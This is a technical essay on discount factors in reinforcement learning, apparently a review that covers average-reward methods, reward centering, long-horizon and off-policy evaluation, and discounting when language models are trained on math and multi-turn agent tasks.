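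Theorists usually exclude such traps by assumption. A task is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, ignoring states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. A task is unichain if each policy has only one group of states that the agent ends up revisiting forever. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking the unichain condition is NP-hard even with full knowledge of the task, so no known method can do it quickly for every large task. Standard methods for solving discounted tasks need neither assumption.

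Without such assumptions, a tiny change in a policy can greatly change its average reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in a state, and leaving takes it permanently to a state with no reward. If it never leaves, its average reward is 1. If it leaves with a probability of one in a million at each step, its average reward is 0, because it will eventually leave. At γ = 0.99, the same change lowers its discounted value only from 100 to 99.99.

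When someone can put a fallen robot back on its feet, the designer can avoid the trap by treating the restart as an ordinary transition with a penalty. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid this way with SAC, using a penalty of 10 per restart. Over 10,000 steps, the resulting policy earned an average reward of 8.01 per step and needed about 164 restarts. A policy trained to maximize reward only up to the next restart earned 6.16 per step and needed 1.4 restarts. The first policy's higher average reward makes it better in practice only if the penalty of 10 reflects how bad a fall is.

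### Estimating values without a contraction

Average-reward methods compare states by their bias, which satisfies a Bellman equation without a discount:

b(s) = E[ r_t − r̄ + b(s_(t+1)) | s_t = s ]

Adding the same constant to b in every state leaves this equation true, so it has infinitely many solutions. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the corresponding update is not a contraction under any measure of distance, so changing the measure can't fix the convergence proof that fails at γ = 1.

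The missing constant does not affect the choice of action, which depends only on differences in value between states. In the café, we can start from a guess of zero and apply undiscounted updates for the usual policy. After the first four updates, a clean machine is worth 4, 2, 3 and 2.5 more than a clogged one, respectively. The true difference is 2.67, and the error halves with each update even though the values keep growing.

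*Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It shows that the gap between the largest and smallest errors across states shrinks geometrically if the optimal policy is unique and settles into a single group of states. Earlier work had suggested that undiscounted value iteration could only converge more slowly. The guarantee weakens as tasks get larger, because the bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the number of states. The result also excludes fixed cycles. In the two-loop task, going right brings the agent back every five steps, so the differences between undiscounted values oscillate forever.

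For programs that learn from samples, Tian and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the bias to average zero over the states the policy visits. Their update contains a product of two averages. Estimating both from the same samples would introduce a systematic error, so they use two independent runs, though they also give a version that needs only one. The estimates converge to a single solution. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the condition number, a measure of how difficult the estimation is, as it does with a discount. In most earlier guarantees for average reward, it grew with the fourth power.

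Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, study how to improve a policy as well as evaluate it. In the family of algorithms they analyze, each update reduces a bound on the gap to the best average reward by a constant factor, until errors in the value estimates limit further progress. They prove that their methods for estimating values need nearly the fewest samples possible.

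They also explain why letting γ approach 1 in discounted guarantees isn't enough to get such results. Converting a discounted error into an error in average reward means multiplying it by 1 − γ. Some discounted bounds grow with the fifth power of the effective horizon, so after conversion they still grow with the fourth. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes such a converted bound about 10,000 times larger.

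Tian and colleagues assume that the policy keeps visiting every state without falling into a fixed cycle, and Arda and Eryilmaz assume this of every policy. Their guarantees, like the bounds of Guo and colleagues, don't cover the two-loop task.

### Reward centering

The expansion of discounted value also suggests a way to make learning more stable when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the café's values are 267.56 for a clean machine and 264.88 for a clogged one. Both are close to the shared term r̄/(1 − γ) = 266.67, which doesn't affect the choice of action. A program that learns this large number separately for each state can easily make errors bigger than the difference of 2.68, which does affect the choice.

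*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes the shared term by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, the method Naik recommends for shifted rewards. The café's values become 0.89 and −1.78. Naik, Wan and colleagues judge the agent by average reward and treat γ as a setting of the algorithm, so their approach also fits the view that discounting is a tool for learning.

The estimate of the average reward has to be accurate, because an error of k shifts every value by k/(1 − γ). A running average of past rewards works if the program is evaluating the policy that produced them. If the rewards came from another policy, the running average converges to that policy's average reward instead. Naik, Wan and colleagues therefore also propose updating the estimate with the TD error, which gives a good approximation even with such data.

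They tested this method with Q-learning on a task in which the program decides which jobs to admit to a group of servers. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. With centering, performance kept improving as γ rose to 1 across a wide range of settings, whereas without it performance deteriorated at high discount factors.

Results were less favorable on larger tasks. Wan and colleagues tested four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, measuring scores relative to a random policy. Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the humanoid's score by 42% to 75% when it restarted automatically after falls. Centering raised the average score by 9% for PPO and 158% for SAC. Most of SAC's gain came from one swimming robot, and its average gain over the other 14 tasks was about 7%. With centering, long-run performance still declined as γ approached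 1, but much less sharply. Programmers who judge an agent by average reward may therefore still need to tune γ for training on tasks of this size.

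## What it takes to estimate a policy's value over a long horizon

People who use γ as a learning tool lower it because distant rewards are hard to estimate, while people who favor average reward want distant rewards to count in full. Part of this disagreement is about how much more data a program needs to estimate a policy's value over 100 steps than over 10. That depends on how accurate the estimate has to be and on whether the data come from the policy itself or from a different one.

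### Averaging sampled returns

Monte Carlo evaluation runs the policy many times and averages the returns. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from the true value, and Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, begin their survey of learning from recorded data with it. If every return lies between 0 and V_max, the probability that the average of n independent returns is wrong by more than ε is at most

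2 exp(−2nε²/V_max²)

For rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is 1/(1 − γ). Setting the probability to 5% and solving for n gives about 1.84 × V_max²/ε² episodes.

| γ | Largest possible value | Episodes for an error of 1 | Episodes for an error of 10% of the largest value | Steps in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 184 | 184 | 8,100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 18,400 | 184 | 84,500 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.84 million | 184 | 847,000 |

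The last column assumes that each episode runs long enough to capture 99% of the largest possible value. An error of 1 is a tenth of the largest value at γ = 0.9 but a hundredth at γ = 0.99, so the third column requires greater relative precision as γ rises. If the allowed error grows in proportion to the largest value, the number of episodes stays the same and only their length increases.

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. Suppose one policy earns 0.1 more than another on every step. Their values differ by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99, so a larger error is acceptable at the longer horizon. If the better policy instead earns a single extra reward of 1 at the start, the difference is 1 at both discount factors, and detecting it may take 100 times as many episodes at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

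Hoeffding's inequality also allows for returns that vary as much as their range permits. If a coin toss at the start decides whether every reward is 0 or 1, returns at γ = 0.99 have a standard deviation of 50, and estimating the value to within 1 takes about 9,600 episodes. If a separate coin toss decides each reward, the high and low rewards mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation falls to about 3.5 and about 48 episodes are enough. The spread of the sampled returns is therefore a better guide to the number of episodes needed than the horizon alone.

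### Replacing the tail by an estimate

A Monte Carlo return includes the randomness of every step after the current one. TD learning avoids most of this randomness by using the estimated value of the next state in place of the rest of the return. In the café, if the estimated value of a clean machine is already correct, at 27.59 for γ = 0.9, one hour of descaling gives the value of a clogged machine as 0.9 × 27.59 = 24.83. Monte Carlo evaluation would have to average over all the later times the machine might clog.

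The saving depends on the quality of the estimate, which is poor at first. Tian and colleagues use as their benchmark a guarantee for discounted TD in which the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − γ)² if everything else stays fixed. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that number by 100, the same factor as for Monte Carlo evaluation with a fixed error.

Using estimates to update estimates can also make errors grow without bound. Suppose a program estimates the values of two states as w and 2w, where w is the only parameter. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. If the data contain only moves from the first state to the second, a TD update with step size 0.1 adds 0.1 × (2γw − w) to w. At γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 updates the error is more than 11,000 times its initial size. The error shrinks only if γ is below 0.5.

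This failure requires a combination that researchers call the "deadly triad": TD updates, a model that shares parameters between states, and data that don't match the policy being evaluated. More data doesn't fix it. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showing that a closely related method can diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true values exactly.

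De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, remove the feedback by learning a separate value for each number of steps remaining. Let v_h(s) be the estimated value with h steps left. The program moves v_h(s) towards

r + γv_(h−1)(s′), with v_0 = 0

This is the café's backward pass with sampled transitions in place of known probabilities. No estimate is used in its own update target. In the two-state example, the program has a separate parameter w_h for each horizon. The target for w_1 is exactly 0, so w_1 shrinks by 10% per update. Once w_1 is close to 0, the target for w_2 is too, and so on up to the longest horizon.

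But stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a flaw in the data left w_1 at 0.01 instead of 0, w_2 would settle at 0.0198 and w_11 at about 9.3, because each extra step multiplies the error by 2γ.

De Asis and colleagues tested the method on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task with zero rewards on which ordinary TD diverges. They used γ = 0.99 and horizons up to 100. The parameters grew at first, because all horizons started from the same wrong values, but then converged to the correct answer.

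The method requires one update per horizon at every step, which is why Sutton, who described it in 1988, didn't test it. When the policy is fixed, the program can add up n real rewards before using an estimate, so it needs estimates for only every nth horizon. For H = 100 and n = 10, this takes 19 operations per step instead of 100. A program that is also choosing actions can't do this without approximations, because the best action may differ at each horizon it skips.

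A program that can learn values over a long horizon may still do better by acting on values over a shorter one. In a maze where 75% of moves were random, the best policy took about 62 steps on average to get out. De Asis and colleagues tried undiscounted horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps, and 16 worked best. On a simulated lunar lander, their method with H = 64 improved more steadily than DQN, a standard deep-learning version of Q-learning. DQN diverged immediately at γ = 1. Neither program used a target network, a common device that keeps the targets fixed for a while. The stability argument doesn't strictly cover the lunar lander result, because it assumes separate parameters for each horizon, and here the horizons shared layers of one neural network.

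### Endings and interruptions

When the recording stops but the task continues, the TD target for the last step should be the reward r plus the discounted estimated value of the last state, as Pardo and colleagues compute it. When the task itself ends, there are no later rewards to estimate, so the target is r alone.

Suppose a task pays 1 per step forever, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100, and it is recorded in pieces of 100 steps. The return within each piece falls from 63.4 at the first step to 1 at the last. If a TD program treats each cut as the end of the task and its state doesn't include the time step, one update in 100 omits the value of all later steps. The estimate then converges to the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99v, which is about 50.3, or half the true value. This error has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9801. Recording pieces of 1,000 steps would raise the estimate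 to about 91.

The opposite mistake, adding a tail to a task that really does end after 100 steps, is just as bad. The task's value is 63.4 at the start and 1 on the last step. A program that adds a tail worth 100 at the end will estimate 100 throughout, which is 36.6 too high at the start and 99 too high on the last step. Removing the tail fixes this only if the program also receives the current time step as input.

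When a recording stops before the episode ends, the estimated value of the remaining rewards doesn't have to be exact. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 20 in the value of the last recorded state changes the estimate 100 steps earlier by only 0.99^100 × 20 ≈ 7.3, and further updates reduce that error.

When Pardo and colleagues ran their experiments, a popular set of robot simulations treated time-outs as the end of the task by default. They showed the consequences on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The standard program always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to reach it. A program that was also given the remaining time as an input stayed put when both goals were out of reach. A program that instead added an estimate of the return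 after each time-out learned to go for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is right if the time limit exists only for training.

In another task, a simulated ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, about enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. PPO with the estimated tail reached far more targets than standard PPO.

An earlier study had found that programs that store old transitions and learn from them again can learn much more slowly when the store is large. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this slowdown on a grid with a 200-step limit, and it almost disappeared when they applied the same correction, adding the tail at time-outs. As a policy improves, it runs out of time in different places, so a program that treats time-outs as endings keeps learning from stored endings that no longer occur. These experiments used algorithms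 from 2017 or earlier, but the arithmetic applies to any program that learns from interrupted episodes.

### Learning from another policy's data

Running the target policy, the one being evaluated, is sometimes unsafe. For example, a hospital may have records of past treatment but be unwilling to try a new treatment policy before estimating its value. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value using data from a different policy, called the behavior policy.

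Suppose the café's records come from an apprentice who tosses a coin each hour to decide whether to serve or descale. The owner wants to know the value of the usual policy, which serves when the machine is clean and descales when it is clogged. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by a weight, which is a product of ratios, one for each action. Each ratio is the probability of the action under the target policy (the usual one) divided by its probability under the behavior policy (the coin toss). The ratio is 1/½ = 2 if the apprentice did what the usual policy would have done, and 0 otherwise.

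Over H hours, the weight is therefore 2^H with probability 1/2^H and 0 the rest of the time. Its average is 1, so the estimate is correct on average. The average of its square is 2^H, so its variance is 2^H − 1, or 1,023 at H = 10. Even if every return were exactly 1, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 102,000 episodes at H = 10 and 105 million at H = 20.

One improvement weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, but late rewards are still multiplied by long products. Only heavy discounting offsets this. If the reward at step t is always 1, its weighted and discounted contribution has a variance of γ^(2t) × (2^(t+1) − 1), which grows with t unless γ is below about 0.71. At γ = 0.9, it grows by more than 60% with every step.

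In Jiang and Xie's general bound, if no action ratio exceeds C, the number of episodes needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to C^H × V_max²/ε². Long horizons are practical under this bound only if the two policies are very similar. At H = 100, C^H is 2.7 for C = 1.01 but about 13,800 for C = 1.1.

The café shows why this is wasteful. Importance sampling uses only the episodes in which the apprentice happened to follow the usual policy from start to finish, yet every episode passes through the same two states. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, therefore weight individual steps by how often each policy visits the state:

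weight(s, a) = (target's share of time in s / behavior policy's share of time in s) × (target's probability of a / behavior policy's probability of a)

The apprentice has a clean machine two-thirds of the time, and so does a barista who follows the usual policy. The first ratio is therefore 1 in both states, and the weight is 2 or 0 however long the record is. Averaging the weighted rewards gives ⅔ × ½ × 2 × 4 ≈ 2.67 per hour, which is the usual policy's average reward. With a discount, discounted visit proportions replace the shares of time.

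In most tasks, it is unknown how often the target policy would visit each state, so Liu and colleagues estimate the first ratio from a balance condition. In an endless task, the share of time that the target policy spends in a state must equal the rate at which it arrives there from all states. The program searches for ratios that make the recorded transitions satisfy this condition after reweighting them for the target policy's actions. It measures violations with a set of test functions and minimizes the largest one.

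This estimate assumes that the behavior policy visits every state, the target policy has a unique long-run distribution over states, and the test functions are varied enough to detect errors that matter. It also requires knowing both policies' action probabilities.

In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, the method was almost as accurate as running the target policy itself. As episodes got longer, its estimates improved while those from ordinary importance sampling got worse. Its estimates were also generally better in tasks that involved balancing a pendulum and controlling simulated traffic lights. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for some tasks, every estimator's error must depend exponentially on the horizon. Their method works by exploiting structure that those tasks lack.

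### What recent work says about the horizon

Work from 2025 and 2026 clarifies which structure is enough. Jiang and Xie analyze methods that estimate the value of each action in each state. Let K be the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. These methods need a number of recorded transitions proportional to K/(1 − γ)⁴ for a fixed error, or K/(1 − γ)² for an error that is a fixed share of the largest value. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same K multiplies the data needed by 10,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. By comparison, 2^H grows by a factor of about 10^27 between H = 10 and H = 100.

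The guarantee also requires the set of candidate value functions to satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman update to any candidate gives another candidate in the set. This is hard to check, and a larger model isn't necessarily more likely to satisfy it, because the set must also contain the update of every candidate the larger model adds.

Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) do not assume Bellman completeness in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*. They assume that the value of every policy that depends only on the current state is a weighted sum of d known features. Their result also requires complete trajectories, a known behavior policy, and data in which no state-action pair is more than K times rarer than under any such policy. The required number of trajectories grows as K⁵H⁷d³/ε², up to logarithmic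 factors.

Doubling the horizon multiplies this number by 128. For K = 2, H = 10, d = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 320 billion trajectories, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper bound, and the true requirement may be far lower, but even without exponential growth, the number of trajectories can be too large to collect in practice.

The assumptions are hard to weaken. If the data consist of separate transitions instead of complete trajectories, the amount of data needed can grow with the number of states. If the model can represent the target policy's values but not those of other policies, the amount needed can grow exponentially with H, even with complete trajectories. Tkachuk and colleagues take both negative results from earlier papers.

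Hidden states can bring back exponential growth even when the data cover every state and action well. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) describes a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step, the agent either continues in its lane or passes through one of two gates, each leading to a particular lane. The final reward is 1 with probability ¼ in one lane and ¾ in the other. Nobody knows which lane the agent enters if it continues on the first step. The target policy always continues, so its value is either ¼ or ¾.

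The behavior policy visits each lane at least a third of the time and takes every action with probability at least 1/6. But passing through any gate erases the effect of the first step, so only episodes that never pass through one are informative. Their share is ⅓ × (⅔)^(H−2), or about one in 22,400 at H = 24. Even the best possible estimator needs 43 episodes at H = 4 and 143,982 at H = 24 to identify the right value nine times out of ten. Seven fresh episodes from the target policy are enough at any horizon.

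The paper is a single-author preprint about a task designed to be difficult, though Jajoo reports that the proof checker Lean has verified the main results. It does not contradict Tkachuk and colleagues because their behavior policy depends only on a state described in the data, while in Jajoo's task the agent's lane is hidden and the behavior policy depends on past actions.

### When a long horizon is affordable

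A long horizon is practical only if the value estimates are accurate enough to choose between policies at that horizon. If both policies can be run, this is easy to test by checking whether the difference between their average returns is large compared with its standard error. When returns vary little, this can take far fewer episodes than the number given by Hoeffding's inequality.

When the data come from another policy, the most convincing way to check a value estimate is to run a small set of fresh episodes with the target policy. An evaluator could estimate the target policy's value from the old data at 10, 20 and 40 steps and compare each estimate with the fresh returns. If the error stays a similar share of the largest possible value, the longer horizon is probably feasible. If the error multiplies with every few extra steps, the estimates may depend on a few lucky episodes. Where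 fresh episodes are impossible, using a long horizon requires assumptions about coverage and hidden states that may be impossible to confirm from the old data.

The comparison should use the evaluation discount factor, because a lower γ can make a hard problem look easy. In Jajoo's corridor at H = 24, a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the final reward by 0.089, so the two possible values differ by only 0.044. A guess halfway between them meets Jajoo's error limit of 1/8 without any data, but the undiscounted value could be either ¼ or ¾.

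## Whether language models should be trained with a discount

People who train language models with reinforcement learning usually leave out the discount. Answers and tool-use sessions are limited in length, so the return is always finite without one. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have given conflicting results on whether a discount would still help.

### Tokens and turns as steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon H is the largest number of tokens the programmer allows. On a mathematics problem, a checking program typically gives a reward of 1 at the end for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All earlier rewards are 0.

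With γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, so training maximizes the success rate people use to judge the model. With γ below 1, a correct answer that ends at the τ-th token has a return of γ^(τ−1), so shorter correct answers have higher returns. A wrong answer has a return of 0 at any length, so discounting does not directly encourage shorter wrong answers, whereas a fixed penalty per token would.

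If the model can use tools, such as running code, researchers often treat a whole turn (everything the model writes before the tool responds) as one step. The effect of a given discount factor γ depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. With γ = 0.95 per turn, a final reward after 30 turns has a weight of 0.21. With γ = 0.99 per token, a final reward after 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.00004, so solving a problem that takes that long would add almost nothing to the return.

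If each turn has 500 tokens, a discount of 0.95 per turn equals about 0.9999 per token. The incentives still differ, because a per-turn discount penalizes splitting the same text into more turns but not reasoning longer within a turn, while a per-token discount does the reverse.

Adding k steps is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/γ^k. With γ = 0.9999 per token, 100 more tokens must raise the success rate by about 1% in relative terms, and with γ = 0.999, by 10.5%. With γ = 0.95 per turn, ten more turns must raise it by 67%.

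### The case for discounting tokens

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a mild discount can shorten answers at no cost in accuracy. Let p be a policy's success rate, L the average length of its correct answers, and ε = 1 − γ. For small ε, (1 − ε)^(τ−1) is close to 1 − ε(τ − 1). Averaging over the correct answers gives

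expected discounted return = p × (1 − ε(L − 1)) + remainder

The remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε² in absolute value. As γ approaches 1, the length term and the remainder both go to zero, so any difference in success rate eventually outweighs them. If two policies have the same success rate, the one with the shorter correct answers eventually has the higher discounted return, because the remainder shrinks faster than the length term.

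A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a policy has the highest success rate of any policy the model can represent and, among policies with that rate, the shortest correct answers. They also prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the set of policies is finite.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time with 200 tokens and another succeeds 91% of the time with 300. The second has the higher discounted return only if γ^100 is above 90/91, or γ is above about 0.99989. At γ = 0.999, the first policy has a return of 0.74 and the second 0.67, so training would favor the first and give up one percentage point of accuracy.

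The theory is little help in choosing a value of γ. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the bound on the remainder falls below 0.01 only when γ exceeds 0.99993. Ayoub and colleagues also use Grand-Clément and Petrik's method to derive an explicit value of γ that is always high enough. But the formula for that value raises large numbers to the power of the number of states, and for a language model every possible text is a state.

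So they choose γ by trial. They first tune the undiscounted program, then lower γ as far as they can without reducing accuracy on the training problems. Their reward for an answer with K reasoning tokens is

γ^K × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + a reward for correct formatting

The discount doesn't apply to the formatting reward or count the tokens of the final answer. Discounting the entire response lowered accuracy on one test by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes dropped tags that the checking program needed, or left zeros off long numbers.

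Ayoub and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The original form of GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. Where it affected the comparison, they also adjusted the number of sampled answers so that both versions were trained on similar amounts of text.

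On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, discounting cut the average length of Qwen2.5 7B's responses from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.07%. Llama 3 8B's responses became 13% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. On MATH, a harder set, both models' responses became about 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points.

The equal accuracy is partly due to how they picked the configurations. Among the discounted runs that matched or beat the undiscounted run on the training problems, they reported the one with the shortest responses. This is a fair way to look for a useful γ, and they measured the final results on separate problems. The results show that some discount was harmless for these models and tasks, but an arbitrary value close to 1 might not be. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce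 accuracy.

Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, even seemed to gain accuracy. Phi-4 rose from 14.0% to 19.3% on the AIME 2025 competition and from 51% to 61% on AMC 2023, with responses more than a third shorter. But AIME has only 30 problems, and the AMC scores are consistent with a set of 40. At a score of 14%, 30 problems give a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the AIME gain. Repeating the evaluation five times doesn't reduce this error much, because each run uses the same 30 problems. On the larger OlympiadBench, Phi-4 lost 1.2 points and Qwen2.5 14B lost 0.4.

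### Discounting turns in short tasks

When a task takes only a few turns, much stronger discounts can work. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, trained a small Qwen3 model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model needed fewer turns and approached binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

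In their example, the model trained at γ = 0.9 searches this way and has only one number left after five guesses. The model trained at γ = 0.999 guesses unsystematically, repeats a guess and runs out of attempts. Winning on the tenth guess instead of the fifth reduces the value of the win by 41% at γ = 0.9 but only 0.5% at γ = 0.999, so the second model gained little by winning sooner.

Guessing games are an easy case for discounting because the fastest strategy is also reliable. Binary search needs at most six guesses, and no player gains by taking longer. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for games and for questions that require a search engine, but γ = 1 for their other tasks, including mathematics and code.

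In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used a far stronger discount to train a model that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, gets feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs, and revises it. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scores 0. The return for each turn is its own score plus the later scores, discounted by γ = 0.4 per revision.

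This discount is meant to divide credit between revisions, not to save time. Suppose the first kernel fails and scores 0, and the next three each score 1.3. With γ = 1, the failed kernel has a return of 3.9, while the last kernel has a return of only 1.3 because nothing follows it. With γ = 0.4, the failed kernel's return falls to 0.81 and the last kernel's stays at 1.3. The failed kernel still gets some credit for leading to working ones, but less than the last kernel gets.

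Baronio and colleagues compared only γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8. Training with γ = 0.4 and adding up later scores gave the most improvement over eight revisions. The final model's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on single attempts and 0.53 before training. Since they didn't try γ = 1, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from discounting. They also tried penalizing long responses, which made training worse.

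Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, tried four discount factors on mathematics problems with at most three turns. Average scores were 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. They conclude that 0.9 is best.

That conclusion is doubtful. The figures for γ = 1 are identical to those of a version that also lacked partial credit for wrong answers, so the comparison probably mixes the effects of removing the discount and removing partial credit. When neither version had partial credit, the undiscounted one scored higher, at 46.2% against 45.3%. Both gaps are under one percentage point, and half of each average comes from a test with 30 problems.

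### The case against discounting turns

Longer tasks give the clearest evidence against discounting. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications in which a model might have to move one alarm and switch off the others. A session can last 50 turns. After each turn in training, a program reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete, and the model earns a reward for any increase in the share of checks that pass.

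Each turn's credit has two parts. One compares the whole session with other attempts at the same task and has no discount. The other depends on the rewards from that turn onward, and Ma and colleagues tested it with γ = 0.95 and γ = 1 (no discount). Removing the discount raised task completion more for larger models, from 68.5% to 71.5% for the smallest, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the middle one and from 65.1% to 78.7% for the largest.

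Each figure is an average of three training runs. The discounted runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 7.4 points, so the gain for the smallest model is the least certain. GiGPO, another algorithm that assigns credit to individual turns, also did 5.5 and 17.4 points better without a discount on the two larger models, and about the same on the smallest.

Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". Suppose a model adds a turn that leaves the applications unchanged, such as looking something up. Every reward after that turn arrives one turn later, so it is multiplied by γ once more. The credit for each earlier turn falls by 1 − γ times the discounted value of those rewards, or 5% of that value at γ = 0.95. The penalty is the same whether the extra turn was wasted or prevented a mistake.

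The penalty had a strong effect on which sessions the program reinforced. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time. When Ma and colleagues recalculated credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16% of groups. The discounted models learned to finish sooner, as the results for the middle model show:

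| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 95.2% | 14.0 | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 78.7% | 18.0 | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 19.4% | 24.1 | 9.8% |

On the hard tasks, the discounted model does worse than the undiscounted model even when measured by discounted return, so its greater speed doesn't make up for its additional failures. If we count only the final reward and treat every session as average in length, its discounted return is 0.098 × 0.95^23.1 ≈ 0.030, compared with 0.194 × 0.95^30.2 ≈ 0.041 for the undiscounted model. The discounted model is ahead only on the easy tasks, by 0.455 to 0.432.

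A likely reason is that one network handles all the tasks, so a habit of stopping early that helps on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Another experiment by Ma and colleagues supports this. They applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded, where stopping early seems least risky. The mid-sized model's success on hard tasks still fell from 19.4% to 15.4%, and overall completion fell by more than 4 points for both larger models. The smallest model was unaffected.

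### Does discounting fit group-relative training?

Ma and colleagues also cite *GEM* as evidence that discounting is incompatible with methods like GRPO. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, which is easy for a single answer. *GEM* argues that in a session with many turns, the program would need several continuations from each turn, then several from each turn of those, so the number of sessions would grow exponentially.

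Programmers usually avoid this by treating the whole session as one action with one reward. A task with a single action has no later steps to discount, which makes γ effectively 1. The model then gets no extra reward for finishing quickly, so some programmers set a strict limit on turns instead of discounting.

Liu and colleagues object to GRPO, not to discounting. They recommend REINFORCE, an older algorithm that can give each turn its own discounted return, and they normalize those returns across the whole batch. GRPO also allows some forms of discounting. For example, Ayoub and colleagues multiply the final reward by γ^K before comparing answers, so each answer still has a single reward.

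GRPO can make a mild discount act like a strong one. Suppose a group has two answers, both correct, one with 100 tokens and the other with 200. At γ = 0.9999 their rewards are about 0.990 and 0.980. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1 and −1. At γ = 0.999999 the rewards are almost equal, but the result is still +1 and −1. Moving γ closer to 1 therefore barely weakens the pressure to shorten answers to questions that the model always gets right. If the group also contains wrong answers, the difference between right and wrong dominates, and length has little effect.

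### What could explain the disagreement

Differences in γ alone can't explain these results, because the strongest discount belongs to a successful project:

| Work | Step | γ | Length of a typical task | Weight of the last reward at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | revision | 0.4 | 4 revisions | 0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues | guess | 0.9 | 5 guesses | 0.66 |
| Ding and colleagues | turn | 0.9 | up to 3 turns | 0.81 |
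| Ma and colleagues | turn | 0.95 | 31 turns (hard tasks) | 0.21 |

Combining γ with task length helps, but the result from Baronio and colleagues remains an exception, because their model receives a score after every revision and so doesn't depend on a distant final reward. Whether extra steps increase the chance of success matters more. A good player of the guessing game doesn't need extra steps, and many of the tokens in the mathematics answers also seem to have been unnecessary. On AppWorld's hard tasks, however, the undiscounted model took seven more turns and succeeded twice as often.

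The researchers also asked different questions. Ayoub and colleagues looked for a γ that didn't lower training accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested 0.95, GiGPO's default, but nothing between 0.95 and 1. A discount of 0.999 per turn would reduce the final reward of a 31-turn session by only 3%. Their results don't rule out that it might save some turns without reducing the number of tasks completed.

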